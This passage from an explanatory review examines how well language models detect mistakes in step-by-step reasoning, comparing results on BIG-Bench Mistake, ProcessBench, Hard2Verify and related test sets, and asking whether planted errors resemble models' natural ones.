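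Hiding the step from GPT-4 at first also helped. GPT-4 scored 74.33% when both stages were merged into a single prompt, and Jiang and colleagues think it relied on the step it was shown instead of doing its own analysis.

Redoing a step works only if the checker can do the step correctly. On 300 competition-style problems from PRM800K, the same prompts raised GPT-4's score only from 33.33% to 45.33%. Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in PRM800K's labels, but the arithmetic result doesn't carry over to harder mathematics.

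### The 2026 retest

Three years after the original test, *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested 16 newer models on BIG-Bench Mistake. This was a preliminary to the paper's main experiments, which alter a model's own reasoning. Most of the 16 were *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer. The table compares three of them with GPT-4. Its second row gives GPT-4's best result on each task from any of the methods above, including the two-stage prompts for arithmetic.

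| Checker | Dyck | Logical deduction | Arithmetic | Shuffled objects | Word sorting | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, as listed in the retest | 17.1 | 40.7 | 44.0 | 62.3 | 35.0 | 39.8 |
| GPT-4, best method for each task | 44.3 | 67.7 | 83.0 | 90.7 | 44.3 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 15.2 | 57.2 | 76.0 | 82.9 | 2.8 | 46.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.5 | 78.3 | 90.7 | 92.0 | 50.7 | 77.0 |
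| o3 | 88.7 | 82.7 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 64.3 | 83.7 |

The GPT-4 scores in the retest are identical to its whole-trace scores from 2023, when it had to answer immediately, the method that gave its worst results overall. Reasoning models can work through every step before they answer, which GPT-4 could not do in that test. Even R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model small enough to run on a laptop, beat GPT-4's listed score on arithmetic, 55.3 to 44.0.

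With GPT-4's best method for each task, o3's lead shrinks from 44 points to 18. This comparison favors GPT-4, because it picks GPT-4's methods in hindsight and gives o3 no such choice. On shuffled objects, o3's lead nearly disappears. On Dyck languages, which have by far the longest traces, o3 still scores twice as high as GPT-4's best. The newer models are clearly better at this, but by less than the retest suggests.

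Comparing two Qwen3 models of the same size shows more clearly what reasoning adds. The version that reasons at length scored within a point of the other on arithmetic and shuffled objects, but much higher on logical deduction (76.8 to 57.2), Dyck languages (38.1 to 15.2) and word sorting (50.8 to 2.8). Reasoning training doesn't guarantee a high score, though. R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a larger reasoning model, scored 25.0 on logical deduction, below even GPT-4's whole-trace result.

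Von Recum and colleagues published only accuracies, so the false alarm rates are mostly unknown, though the trace counts set some limits. In arithmetic, 238 of the 300 traces contain a labelled mistake. Since o3 was right on 273 traces, it must have accepted at least 35 of the 62 without one. In logical deduction, six traces are correct, so a checker could reject all of them and lose only two percentage points of accuracy.

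### What the remaining errors may be

o3 may have lost some points because of wrong labels. The arithmetic set has 255 traces with a wrong answer but only 238 with a labelled mistake, so at least 17 traces reach a wrong answer without a labelled mistake. Tyen assumed in the blog post that a wrong answer guarantees a mistake. If that is true, at least 17 of the 300 labels are wrong, and a perfect checker would score no more than 94.3%. Alternatively, the exact-match comparison may have rejected some right answers because of their format.

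Six of the 16 models, from 14-billion-parameter ones up to o3, scored between 90.3 and 91.4 on arithmetic, which is consistent with a ceiling. The doubtful labels could also explain many of the apparent false alarms in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, where GPT-4 rejected 23 of the 62 traces labeled correct.

In word sorting, a checker that treats the missing "hypochlorite" as harmless shorthand will give an answer that differs from the label, even though it has read the trace correctly. The reasoning models in the retest probably scored lower on this task because, unlike the 2023 checkers, they had no worked examples showing what counted as a mistake.

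Models still have considerable room to improve on Dyck languages. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, reuses PaLM 2's Dyck traces. GPT-4o scored 8.0% on them, while the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini scored 56.0% and 55.0%.

The prompt also affects how well reasoning models perform. Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026), in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, trained a small model to write prompts for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the Dyck task from *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Gemini scored 63.33% with an ordinary prompt and 91.25% with a learned one. The learned prompts had changed from asking for an expert's opinion to prescribing a strict procedure for tracking the puzzle's state. The evaluation used fewer than 50 examples, so the scores are uncertain by about 13 and 6 points respectively, but the gain is too large to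 be due to chance.

Both 2026 papers tested models from 2025 or earlier, so neither reports a score for a model released in 2026. On arithmetic and shuffled objects, we would learn little from such a result if the labels already limit how high a model can score.

### How much of "cannot find" was true

The claim was fair for GPT-3.5-Turbo and PaLM 2, which performed poorly under every method the researchers tried on them, but it was too strong for GPT-4 even in 2023. With written reasoning, GPT-4 located 92% of the errors on shuffled objects and accepted 80% of the correct traces, for a balanced F1 of about 86. The paper's title is stronger than its text, which concludes that models could not find mistakes "reliably".

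Scoring a checker on the exact location of an error also understates its ability to detect that there is one. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo analysed each step without special instructions and then gave a verdict. It rejected 98% of the flawed arithmetic traces, but its accuracy was only 65% when it had to name the first wrong step in a flawed trace or accept a correct one. A system that only needs to discard bad solutions could have used those rejections.

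Tyen and colleagues contrasted the models' scores with the close agreement among annotators who had no special expertise. But the annotators could see the correct answer to each puzzle, and the paper doesn't list that answer among the models' inputs. The annotators' majority verdict was also the key used to score the models, so there is no independent human score to compare with.

*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), which cites the 2023 paper, repeats the broad claim in its title, although the models the claim was about had since been replaced. The low scores from 2023 can't support such a general claim, since a different prompt was enough to overturn one of them within a year.

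The high scores of 2026 have a similar limit. PaLM 2 made these mistakes on puzzles that o3 can largely solve by itself, so o3 can redo each step and compare. A checker may not be able to do this when it checks the work of a model as strong as itself. ProcessBench comes closer to testing that case because it includes solutions from models of different strengths.

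## Are a stronger model's mistakes harder to detect?

A stronger model's mistakes are usually harder for a given checker to detect, sometimes much harder. The best evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who compared solutions from models of different strength on the same problems. Checkers also score lower on test sets built from stronger models' solutions, but those sets also have harder problems and stricter grading, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference is due to the model that wrote the solutions.

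### Fifteen models check one another

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o and 14 open models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, solve problems from 12 benchmarks and then check one another's solutions. The benchmarks provided 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 verbal reasoning problems. Each model wrote 64 solutions to every problem. When checking, the models saw no reference answer and accepted or rejected each solution as a whole.

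Strong models fail mostly on hard problems, while weak models also fail on easy ones, so comparing all their mistakes would mix the effect of which model made the mistake with the effect of the problem's difficulty. The researchers therefore kept only the problems that every model had got wrong at least once. For each problem, they drew one wrong solution per model at random, and they averaged the results over eight such draws.

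In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong solutions but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. A tester who had measured it only on Llama's mistakes would expect it to miss about one wrong solution in three, but it missed about five in six of Qwen3-32B's.

The rate at which checkers accepted correct solutions changed much less. It was above 70% for most pairs of models and approached 100% for the strongest sources. But even a checker that accepts every correct solution, if it detects only 17% of the wrong ones, has a balanced accuracy of 58.5%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

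In a hypothetical example, a developer uses the checker to filter answers from a source that is right 90% of the time, and the checker accepts 98% of the right answers. If it detects 68% of the wrong answers, about 96.5% of the accepted answers are right. If it detects only 17%, the figure is 91.4%, hardly better than the 90% without a checker.

Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern when GPT-4o filtered solutions to fairly easy mathematics problems. Filtering narrowed Gemma2-9B's accuracy gap with Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5. The strongest models gained little from filtering because GPT-4o missed most of their mistakes.

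The fall in detection appeared in all three subject areas and for nearly every checker. It also appeared with Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, and with two other prompts, one of which told the checker to solve the problem first. The fall was apparently smaller for two reasoning models.

### Why a coherent mistake is harder to notice

Zhou and colleagues think a weak model's mistakes are easier to detect because its solutions contain contradictions and basic arithmetic errors, whereas a strong model tends to make one mistake early and then reason correctly from it.

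They illustrate this with a problem in which two people each draw one of the six smallest primes, and the solver must find the probability that the sum is even. The only even prime is 2, so the sum is even if both draw 2 (1 chance in 36) or both draw an odd prime (25 in 36). The answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but then added the odd sums to the even ones and concluded that the probability was 1. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction, rejected the solution and worked out the right answer. GPT-4o left out the pair of twos, stated that both numbers must be odd, and made no other mistake in calculating 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted that solution, although it had solved the same problem when it checked Llama's.

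The unrepaired and carried-through errors in the baker's problem differ in the same way, but here models made both kinds of error themselves.

To see whether the example was typical, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong solutions for three surface faults: a contradiction, a basic mathematical error, or no final answer. Wrong solutions from stronger models were less likely to have such a fault.

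That fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the analysis compares averages for whole models. A better test would measure whether checkers miss a single model's wrong solutions more often when those solutions have no surface faults.

GPT-4.1-mini is also acting as a checker, so if models have trouble seeing strong models' mistakes, it will miss some of them too and report fewer surface faults even where they are just as common. It was told that every solution was wrong, which should have helped, but human readers' judgments would be more convincing.

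Including solutions with no final answer can also raise the detection rate for a weak model's mistakes, because a checker can reject an unfinished solution without following any of the reasoning. Part of a high rate may therefore come from noticing missing answers rather than finding errors in the reasoning.

### Could wrong answer keys explain the gap?

Some reference answers in benchmarks are wrong. If a model solves such a problem correctly, the test counts its answer as a mistake, and a checker that accepts it appears to have missed an error. This affects results for strong models more, because they make few real mistakes.

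Suppose a share *k* of the answer keys is wrong and a source finds the true answer with probability *a*. Ignoring the rare case where a wrong answer happens to match a wrong key, the share of its counted mistakes that are actually right answers is:

*ka* / (*ka* + 1 − *a*)

If 2% of the answer keys are wrong, the share of answers marked wrong that are actually correct is 2% for a source that is right half the time and 27.5% for one that is right 95% of the time.

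Comparing the sources on the same problems doesn't remove this bias and may even increase it. Many easy problems with correct answer keys drop out of the comparison, but problems with wrong keys nearly always stay in, because even the best model is marked wrong on them. On these problems, the strong model's "mistake" is probably the right answer, while the weak model's is more often a real error.

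Still, the bias is very unlikely to account for most of the gap. If Qwen2.5-72B were as good at detecting Qwen3-32B's mistakes as Llama's, at least three quarters of the Qwen3-32B answers counted as mistakes would have to be correct for its detection rate to fall from 68% to 17%.

While building ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues discarded solutions whose final answer contradicted the key but in which experts found no mistake. These made up less than 1% of the total, mostly on olympiad-level problems. The share would be higher if a stronger model had written the solutions, and seeing the reference answers may have influenced the experts. But the share would have to be far higher to reach three quarters.

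### Could the checker share the source's misconceptions?

Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B belong to the same model family, so they may have learned some of the same falsehoods. The most striking comparison is therefore between a weak source unrelated to the checker and a strong source related to it. The shared family may widen this gap, but it can't be the whole explanation, since detection also fell for checkers from other families.

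Capable models from different developers may also make the same mistakes, though the experiment doesn't test this directly. In the primes example, a shared misconception probably isn't why Qwen2.5-72B missed the error, because the model could solve the problem itself. It seems to have followed GPT-4o's argument without doing its own analysis.

Other results suggest that a checker needs more than the ability to solve the problem. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved the easiest mathematics problems nearly every time, but their balanced accuracy as checkers on those problems differed by about 10 points. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the more accurate checker was better at detecting strong models' subtle mistakes.

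Problem difficulty had a different effect from source strength. For ordinary checkers, harder problems led to more false alarms but had no consistent effect on detection. The checkers often worked out their own answer, got it wrong and rejected a correct solution for disagreeing with it. This happened in 39.1% of the false alarms on hard problems.

For the two reasoning models, however, detection also got worse as problems became harder. This complicates comparisons between older and newer test sets, because the newer sets have harder problems and most good checkers are now reasoning models.

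### ProcessBench and its older sources

Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench from 3,400 solutions by 12 open models of the Qwen and Llama families, all released in 2024. The problems come from four collections, ranging from grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) to olympiad problems (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). The task is first-error location, and these are the balanced F1 scores of four checkers:

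| Checker | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.9 | 59.4 | 46.7 | 43.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

Llama-3.3-70B located the first error in 72.5% of incorrect solutions to GSM8K problems, but in only 28.2% of those to Omni-MATH problems. The share of correct solutions it accepted differed much less, at 96.9% for GSM8K and 90.5% for Omni-MATH.

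From left to right in this table, the problems get harder and the models that wrote the solutions get stronger. The researchers left the four least accurate models out of the two olympiad collections. As a result, models with at least 70 billion parameters wrote 18% of the flawed solutions in GSM8K and 47% of those in Omni-MATH. Either change could explain the falling scores.

Zheng and colleagues don't report detection rates for each source. But every record includes the name of the model that wrote the solution, so a tester could calculate these rates within a single collection. With 12 sources and expert labels, comparing them would be a useful check on the results of Zhou and colleagues and would largely avoid the problem of wrong answer keys.

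### How much ProcessBench can still measure

By late 2025, good checkers could nearly always tell whether a ProcessBench solution contained a mistake. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, retested the set while developing a checker of their own. They scored each verdict both strictly, requiring the exact step, and loosely, requiring only a correct judgement on whether there was any error at all. They did the same on OPV-Bench, their new set of 2,202 solutions by reasoning models. In both cases the checkers worked without reference answers:

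| Checker | ProcessBench, exact step | ProcessBench, any error | OPV-Bench, exact step | OPV-Bench, any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.3 | 94.2 | 64.1 | 75.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 79.3 | 94.1 | 64.7 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 79.9 | 92.9 | 67.3 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 73.2 | 87.8 | 66.0 | 70.4 |

These are ordinary F1 scores for recognising correct solutions, so they aren't comparable with the balanced F1 scores above.

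On the loose standard, ProcessBench is even closer to its limit than the table suggests. The precision and recall that Wu and colleagues publish for OlympiadBench imply that gpt-oss-120b accepted only about 3 of the 661 flawed solutions. It also rejected about 14% of the solutions that the experts marked correct, which accounts for nearly all of its disagreements with them. The experts may have missed errors in some of these solutions.

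Wu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the models that wrote ProcessBench's solutions, which didn't reason at length before answering and so made more elementary mistakes than newer models do. They also note that ProcessBench lacks proof problems, which are harder to check.

The lower scores on OPV-Bench are consistent with this, but the set also differs in other ways. More than half of its problems are at undergraduate level, and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote every solution as a summary, so the checker doesn't read the original wording.

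The way the researchers chose solutions for annotation matters even more. For about 80% of the solutions they sent to experts, their current checker had given inconsistent verdicts across repeated runs. The test set comes from this annotated pool, so it probably contains many more borderline cases than a random sample would. That alone would lower the scores, whichever models wrote the solutions.

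### Hard2Verify and its frontier sources

*Hard2Verify* comes closest to testing checkers on strong models' mistakes. Pandit and colleagues took 80 problems from ten recent competitions, including the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one solution per problem. After removing unusable outputs, the researchers had 200 solutions with 1,860 steps in total.

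Fifty-two annotators graded the steps, and three rounds of review followed. Most of the annotators had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. The work took more than 500 hours. The annotators marked 780 steps as wrong, including steps that skipped a necessary case or used a theorem without meeting its conditions.

The published rates imply that 158 of the 200 solutions contain a wrong step and 42 are correct throughout. Rejecting one more correct solution therefore lowers a checker's acceptance rate on correct solutions by 2.4 points, so small differences between checkers mean little.

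The table shows the share of wrong steps that each checker rejected and its balanced F1 on the three tasks:

| Checker | Wrong steps rejected | F1, every step | F1, whole solution | F1, first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.7 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6 | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| o3 | 62.3 | 75.3 | 82.6 | 57.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.7 | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.7 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
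| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 22.1 | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15.3 | 26.4 | 46.9 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.1 | 24.7 | 33.6 | 21.3 |

All eight accepted at least 88% of the correct steps, so they differ mainly in how many mistakes they detect.

The best checkers usually noticed when a solution was flawed. GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions when it judged every step. When asked directly for the first wrong step, it identified that step correctly in only 99 of them. Its balanced F1 for locating the first error rose from 69.7 to 75.7 when the researchers took the location from its step-by-step verdicts instead. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ten points from the same change, while several weaker checkers lost points.

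For gpt-oss-120b, we can make a rough comparison with the older set, ProcessBench. It detected over 99% of the flawed olympiad solutions in ProcessBench but 80% of those in *Hard2Verify*. The first figure comes from a majority vote over eight runs and the second from verdicts on individual steps, so the tests differed even for this checker.

### Why the fall from 78.3 to 37.3 has several causes

Pandit and colleagues highlight the result for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model. Its balanced F1 for first-error location was 78.3 on ProcessBench, among the best scores for that set, and 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*. It would be easy to conclude that stronger sources cost the checker 41 points, but the two sets differ in much more than their sources:

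| | ProcessBench | *Hard2Verify* |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | 12 open models from 2024 | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Problems | Grade school to olympiad | Recent olympiad-level competitions |
| Open-ended problems | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| Unsupported claims | Wrong if they affect the solution's validity | Wrong, under detailed rules on justification |
| Flawed and correct solutions | 2,221 and 1,179 | 158 and 42 |

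Differences in problem difficulty could account for much of the fall in the process reward model's score between the two sets. Within ProcessBench, Llama-3.3-70B scored 40 points lower on Omni-MATH problems than on grade-school problems, which is nearly as large a drop. No frontier model wrote any of those solutions, although the larger open models wrote more of the solutions to the harder problems.

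If a problem has a short final answer, a checker can solve the problem itself and compare answers, or it may have memorized the answer from its training data. Open-ended problems such as proofs have no such answer, so the checker has to follow the argument.

Stricter grading changes which mistakes a checker must find. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved that an equation held for a single value and then treated it as true for all values. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and left one out. The annotators rejected both steps, but ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly good open checker, accepted them. A checker trained mostly on calculations with known answers has had little training in spotting gaps like these.

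Both scores concern only the first wrong step, so the rule that a step is wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake can't have contributed to the fall.

The process reward model's published rates fit 18 correct and 82 flawed solutions, which suggests that the researchers scored it on only half of the set. It accepted just 10 of the correct solutions. It rejected 64 of the flawed ones but located the first error in only 23. So its low score comes partly from false alarms and wrong locations, and less from accepting flawed solutions.

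Qwen2.5-72B's results are another reason not to attribute the difference to the source alone. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, it rejected 17% of Qwen3-32B's wrong solutions. On *Hard2Verify*, whose sources are stronger, it rejected 32% of flawed solutions. It probably did better there because it had to judge every step, which gave it more chances to reject a solution.

### Comparing the three frontier models

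Comparing the three models that wrote the solutions in *Hard2Verify* avoids most of these difficulties, because they all worked on the same competition problems and the annotators graded them by the same rules. Pandit and colleagues found that when these models acted as checkers, each detected a larger share of the wrong steps by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, than of those by the other two.

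The pattern is less consistent among the strongest models. GPT-5 wrote more fully correct solutions than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini's mistakes were the hardest for both models to detect. So a model's strength is only a rough guide to how hard its mistakes are to detect.

These comparisons are also less controlled than those of Zhou and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4 failed on nearly every problem, so its mistakes include some on problems that the other models solved. It also wrote the longest solutions. If one early mistake makes ten later steps wrong, a checker that finds the mistake can get credit for all eleven. This may have raised the detection rate for Claude's steps.

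However, wrong answer keys can't have caused the difference, because people graded the steps directly. The difference therefore independently supports the earlier result.

### Results from 2026

Newer checkers haven't clearly improved on the best scores from 2025. In *Reasoning Jury*, researchers at Amazon ran GPT-5.4 on *Hard2Verify* with the original prompt and got a step-level balanced F1 of 85.3, compared with 85.8 for GPT-5. With their own prompt, which asks for a list of specific defects, the scores were:

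- GPT-5.4: 83.9
- Claude Opus 4.6: 73.7
- Claude Sonnet 4.6: 71.2
- Gemini 3.1 Pro: 69.5
- GLM-5.2, the best open model: 69.4.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost 14 points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro did in 2025. The newer model is unlikely to be that much worse at checking mathematics, so the prompt probably explains much of the difference. A checker asked to list defects may report a mistake only at the step where it arises, and then lose points for every later step that depends on it. GPT-5.4 scored only slightly lower with the new prompt, but the paper compares the two prompts only for that model, so the other models' 2026 scores shouldn't be compared with those from 2025.

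The paper's main experiment combines several checkers into a "jury". Each checker lists defects independently, then they either debate their findings or pass them to another model, which merges them. Three runs of gpt-oss-120b that debated scored 82.3, which is 13 points more than the best of the three runs alone. Most of the gain came from detecting more wrong steps.

Combining the three runs of gpt-oss-120b helped because they evidently found different mistakes. So many of the strong models' mistakes that a single run missed were ones the model could detect but hadn't searched thoroughly enough to find. A longer search also helps. In the original tests by Pandit and colleagues, the same model's score rose from 61.5 at low reasoning effort to 74.6 at high effort.

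Detection depends heavily on how the findings from different runs are combined. A majority vote keeps only the defects that most runs found, and in *Reasoning Jury* it reduced detection to between 38% and 63% of the wrong steps. Pooling every defect that any run reported gave most of the benefit of a debate.

Even the strongest jury, which included GPT-5.4, scored only 84.4. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and the best juries all scored between 82 and 86. This may mean that disputed labels limit the score, or that the remaining mistakes are hard for every current model. A second set of annotators could settle this by regrading the steps where the best checkers agree with each other but not with the labels.

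The jury method also helped outside competition mathematics. On DeltaBench, a set of long reasoning traces that also covers science, coding and general reasoning, a jury of three gpt-oss-120b runs scored 61.5, compared with 58.4 for Claude Opus 4.6.

A strong enough group of checkers can detect nearly all of a capable model's wrong answers if it can raise many objections. The Amazon researchers had Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super write 64 solutions to each of the 30 problems in the 2026 AIME, and a jury of open models reviewed them. The jury reported a defect in 372 of the 384 solutions with a wrong answer, or 97%. It also reported a defect in 505 of the 1,536 solutions with a right answer. Some of those objections were probably justified, since flawed reasoning can lead to a right answer, but without human labels nobody can tell how many were false alarms.

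## Do planted mistakes resemble the ones models make?

Planted mistakes only partly resemble natural ones, and the differences can make a test too easy or too hard. A program can reproduce nearly every mistake that a small model makes in multiplication, yet a model trained to catch the program's mistakes may still miss the natural ones. But people who try to plant bugs that a reviewer will miss can make them harder to find than many of the bugs a model produces by accident.

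### What a planted mistake would have to match

Planted mistakes should be of the same types as the mistakes models make, and in similar proportions. ROSCOE's rules did not ensure this. The mix matters because some types are harder to find, or their detection depends more on the prompt. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested models on reasoning with planted contradictions, invented facts and omissions. The prompt's wording had little effect on how many contradictions and invented facts the checker found. But the checker found only 31% of the omissions with a generic prompt, and 79% with a prompt based on a list of error types. The false alarm rate was 20% with both. With a prompt aimed at omissions, the checker found 90% of them, but the false alarm rate rose to 50%. A test with few omissions would make the first two prompts look almost equally good.

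Planted errors should also fall at the same steps as the model's own. A program often picks a step at random, while a model presumably goes wrong more often at the difficult steps. If a solution has eleven routine steps and one difficult one, random planting puts, on average, eleven out of twelve errors where the model would rarely make one. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) raises a similar possibility for software, that artificial bugs are spread more evenly through a program than real ones.

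A planted mistake should affect later steps as a model's own mistake would. As in the baker's problem, an error that isn't carried through leaves a contradiction. One of the edits by Taşaltı and colleagues avoids this by replacing the correct final answer with the same wrong number everywhere it occurs. The trace then supports its wrong answer, but the first false step is always where that number first appears, usually near the end, whereas a model's own mistake can start anywhere.

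Finally, the wrong step should be one that a model could plausibly write at that point. A model that multiplies 6 by 15 might forget to carry the 3 and write 60, but nothing in the calculation leads to 93. Testers can judge an error's type and consequences by reading the trace, but it is much harder to judge what a model would have written. One group of researchers measured this directly.

### A program that could reproduce nearly every real mistake

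Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that built OPV-Bench, wanted to teach models to correct themselves without reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of computation. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, they trained two versions of each of three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

One version of the model learned only from correct traces. For the other, a fifth of the training traces contained one to four planted errors, each followed by the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. The training taught this version to write that sentence and the correction, but not the wrong step.

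The first task was to multiply four-digit numbers. To make the planted errors realistic, the researchers trained two models on correct traces, read the mistakes that these models made, and wrote a program that produced six similar kinds:

| Planted error | Share in addition steps | Share in other steps |
|---|---|---|
| Add or omit a carry | 50% | 0% |
| Replace two neighbouring digits | 20% | 40% |
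| Replace one digit with any other | 12.5% | 25% |
| Replace one digit with a nearby one | 12.5% | 25% |
| Add a random number from −10 to 10 | 2.5% | 5% |
| Add a random number from −100 to 100 | 2.5% | 5% |

They then checked how well the program reproduced real mistakes. They collected 100 flawed multiplication traces, cut each one off just before its first wrong step, and had the program generate 10,000 wrong versions of that step. At least one version was identical to the model's mistake in 95.3% of cases for Qwen2.5, 99.0% for gemma-3 and 96.0% for Llama-3.2.

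One match in 10,000 attempts is an easy test to pass, but the program often did much better. In 70% of Qwen2.5's traces and 30% of gemma-3's, it had a more than 15% chance of producing the model's exact mistake. Only carry errors can be that likely, because the other types are spread over many possible wrong numbers. So most of Qwen2.5's mistakes in this sample were probably carry errors, which the program planted very often.

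The second task was Sudoku on a 4 × 4 grid. The model could fill a cell only if exactly one number was possible there. Half of the planted errors were invalid moves, such as repeating a number in a row. The other half were moves that filled a cell when more than one number was still possible.

To test recognition, Wu and colleagues cut a trace off right after its first error and had the trained model continue. The model got credit if its next step was "Ah! I made a mistake". The planted errors came from the program, and the natural ones came from the model's twin, which had learned only from correct traces. The paper gives exact recognition rates for three combinations of model and task:

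| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Recognition also fell steeply in the other three combinations. In multiplication, Qwen2.5 still recognised most natural errors but corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of the planted ones.

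### Why the trained models missed natural mistakes

The difficulty of checking doesn't explain the fall. Checking a Sudoku move takes much less work than finding one, yet Qwen2.5's recognition fell most on Sudoku.

A different mix of the two kinds of Sudoku error can't explain the drop from 94% to 8% either. Each kind made up half of the planted errors, so a model that recognised 94% overall must have recognised at least 88% of each. If it had recognised natural errors of each kind as well as planted ones, its total would have been at least 88% whatever the mix. The natural errors must therefore have differed from planted errors of the same kind. The researchers measured how closely their program matched real mistakes only for multiplication, so we don't know how close the match was on Sudoku.

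Wu and colleagues conclude that natural errors depend on context in a way that planted ones do not. The model probably detects an error when the written step differs from the one it would have produced, as planted errors usually do. But the natural errors came from another model trained from the same starting model on the same task, so the checker may tend to make the same mistake at the same step. In a quarter of the cases where Qwen2.5 failed to correct a natural multiplication error, it repeated the original wrong step.

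If that is right, the experiment changed two things at once, because the errors were natural and also came from a near copy of the checker. Natural errors from an unrelated model might have been easier to recognise, but the researchers didn't test this.

How closely the planted errors match a model's own may also matter. The program reproduced Qwen2.5's multiplication errors more readily than gemma-3's, and Qwen2.5's recognition fell less. This is only weak evidence, because the two models differ in other ways. For example, Qwen2.5 solved 92% of the multiplication problems after training on correct traces, so it was also much better than gemma-3 at redoing a step.

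The paper doesn't report how often the models flagged a mistake after a correct step, so we can't calculate a balanced F1. A general tendency to flag mistakes can't explain the fall, though, because the same model was tested on both kinds of error.

These results apply only indirectly to the checkers in most tests. The models were tiny and had been trained to respond to this program's errors with a fixed sentence. The twins trained on correct traces couldn't correct errors at all. A large general-purpose model that has never seen the program can't have learned the patterns in its errors, so its score on planted errors should be less inflated. The results are more directly relevant to process reward models and other checkers that developers train on planted errors and then test on errors of the same kind.

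Wu and colleagues also tried prompting language models to plant the errors. The models often wrote that they were making a mistake, or made one that looked unnatural. PRMBench's "Incorrectly substitute" step has the same problem.

### Natural and planted errors in one test set

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) tests ordinary checkers on both model-made and planted errors. Its test set, PERL, contains 607 solutions to mathematics problems from four collections. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the original solutions. The set includes 203 solutions that reached the right answer, 214 that reached a wrong one, and 190 originally correct solutions in which GPT-4o planted a mathematical or logical error and changed the later steps to match.

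OpenAI's o1-preview labelled every step as correct, as a new mistake, or as valid in itself but reliant on an earlier mistake. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 71 and disagreed with the error labels in five cases.

The checkers had to assign each step to one of the same three classes. The table gives their accuracy on natural errors first and on planted errors second, when they saw the whole solution up to the step in question:

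| Checker | GSM8K | MATH | Orca-Math | MetaMathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.8 / 75.3 | 50.9 / 68.4 | 59.6 / 65.8 | 56.3 / 71.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.4 / 77.0 | 55.6 / 72.8 | 50.3 / 64.3 | 55.6 / 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 47.5 / 67.2 | 53.2 / 67.9 | 50.4 / 60.3 | 47.3 / 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.9 / 54.1 | 40.5 / 53.6 | 41.2 / 53.7 | 43.4 / 53.2 |

All seven checkers in the study scored higher on planted errors than on real ones in all four collections, by 14 points on average. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that planted errors can make models look better at detecting real errors than they are.

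The direction of the gap is probably right, but its size is hard to interpret. The scores include the correct steps in flawed solutions, so they are not detection rates. A checker that accepts every step would score higher on a set with fewer wrong steps.

The published results suggest that in GSM8K solutions with natural errors, about 34% of the steps are correct, 36% contain a new mistake and 30% rely on an earlier one. There are no matching figures for planted errors. But Qwen2.5 7B accepted every step of the correct GSM8K solutions, so it probably accepted most steps in the flawed ones too, yet it scored 13 points higher on planted errors than on natural ones. Much of that gap may come from planted solutions having more correct steps.

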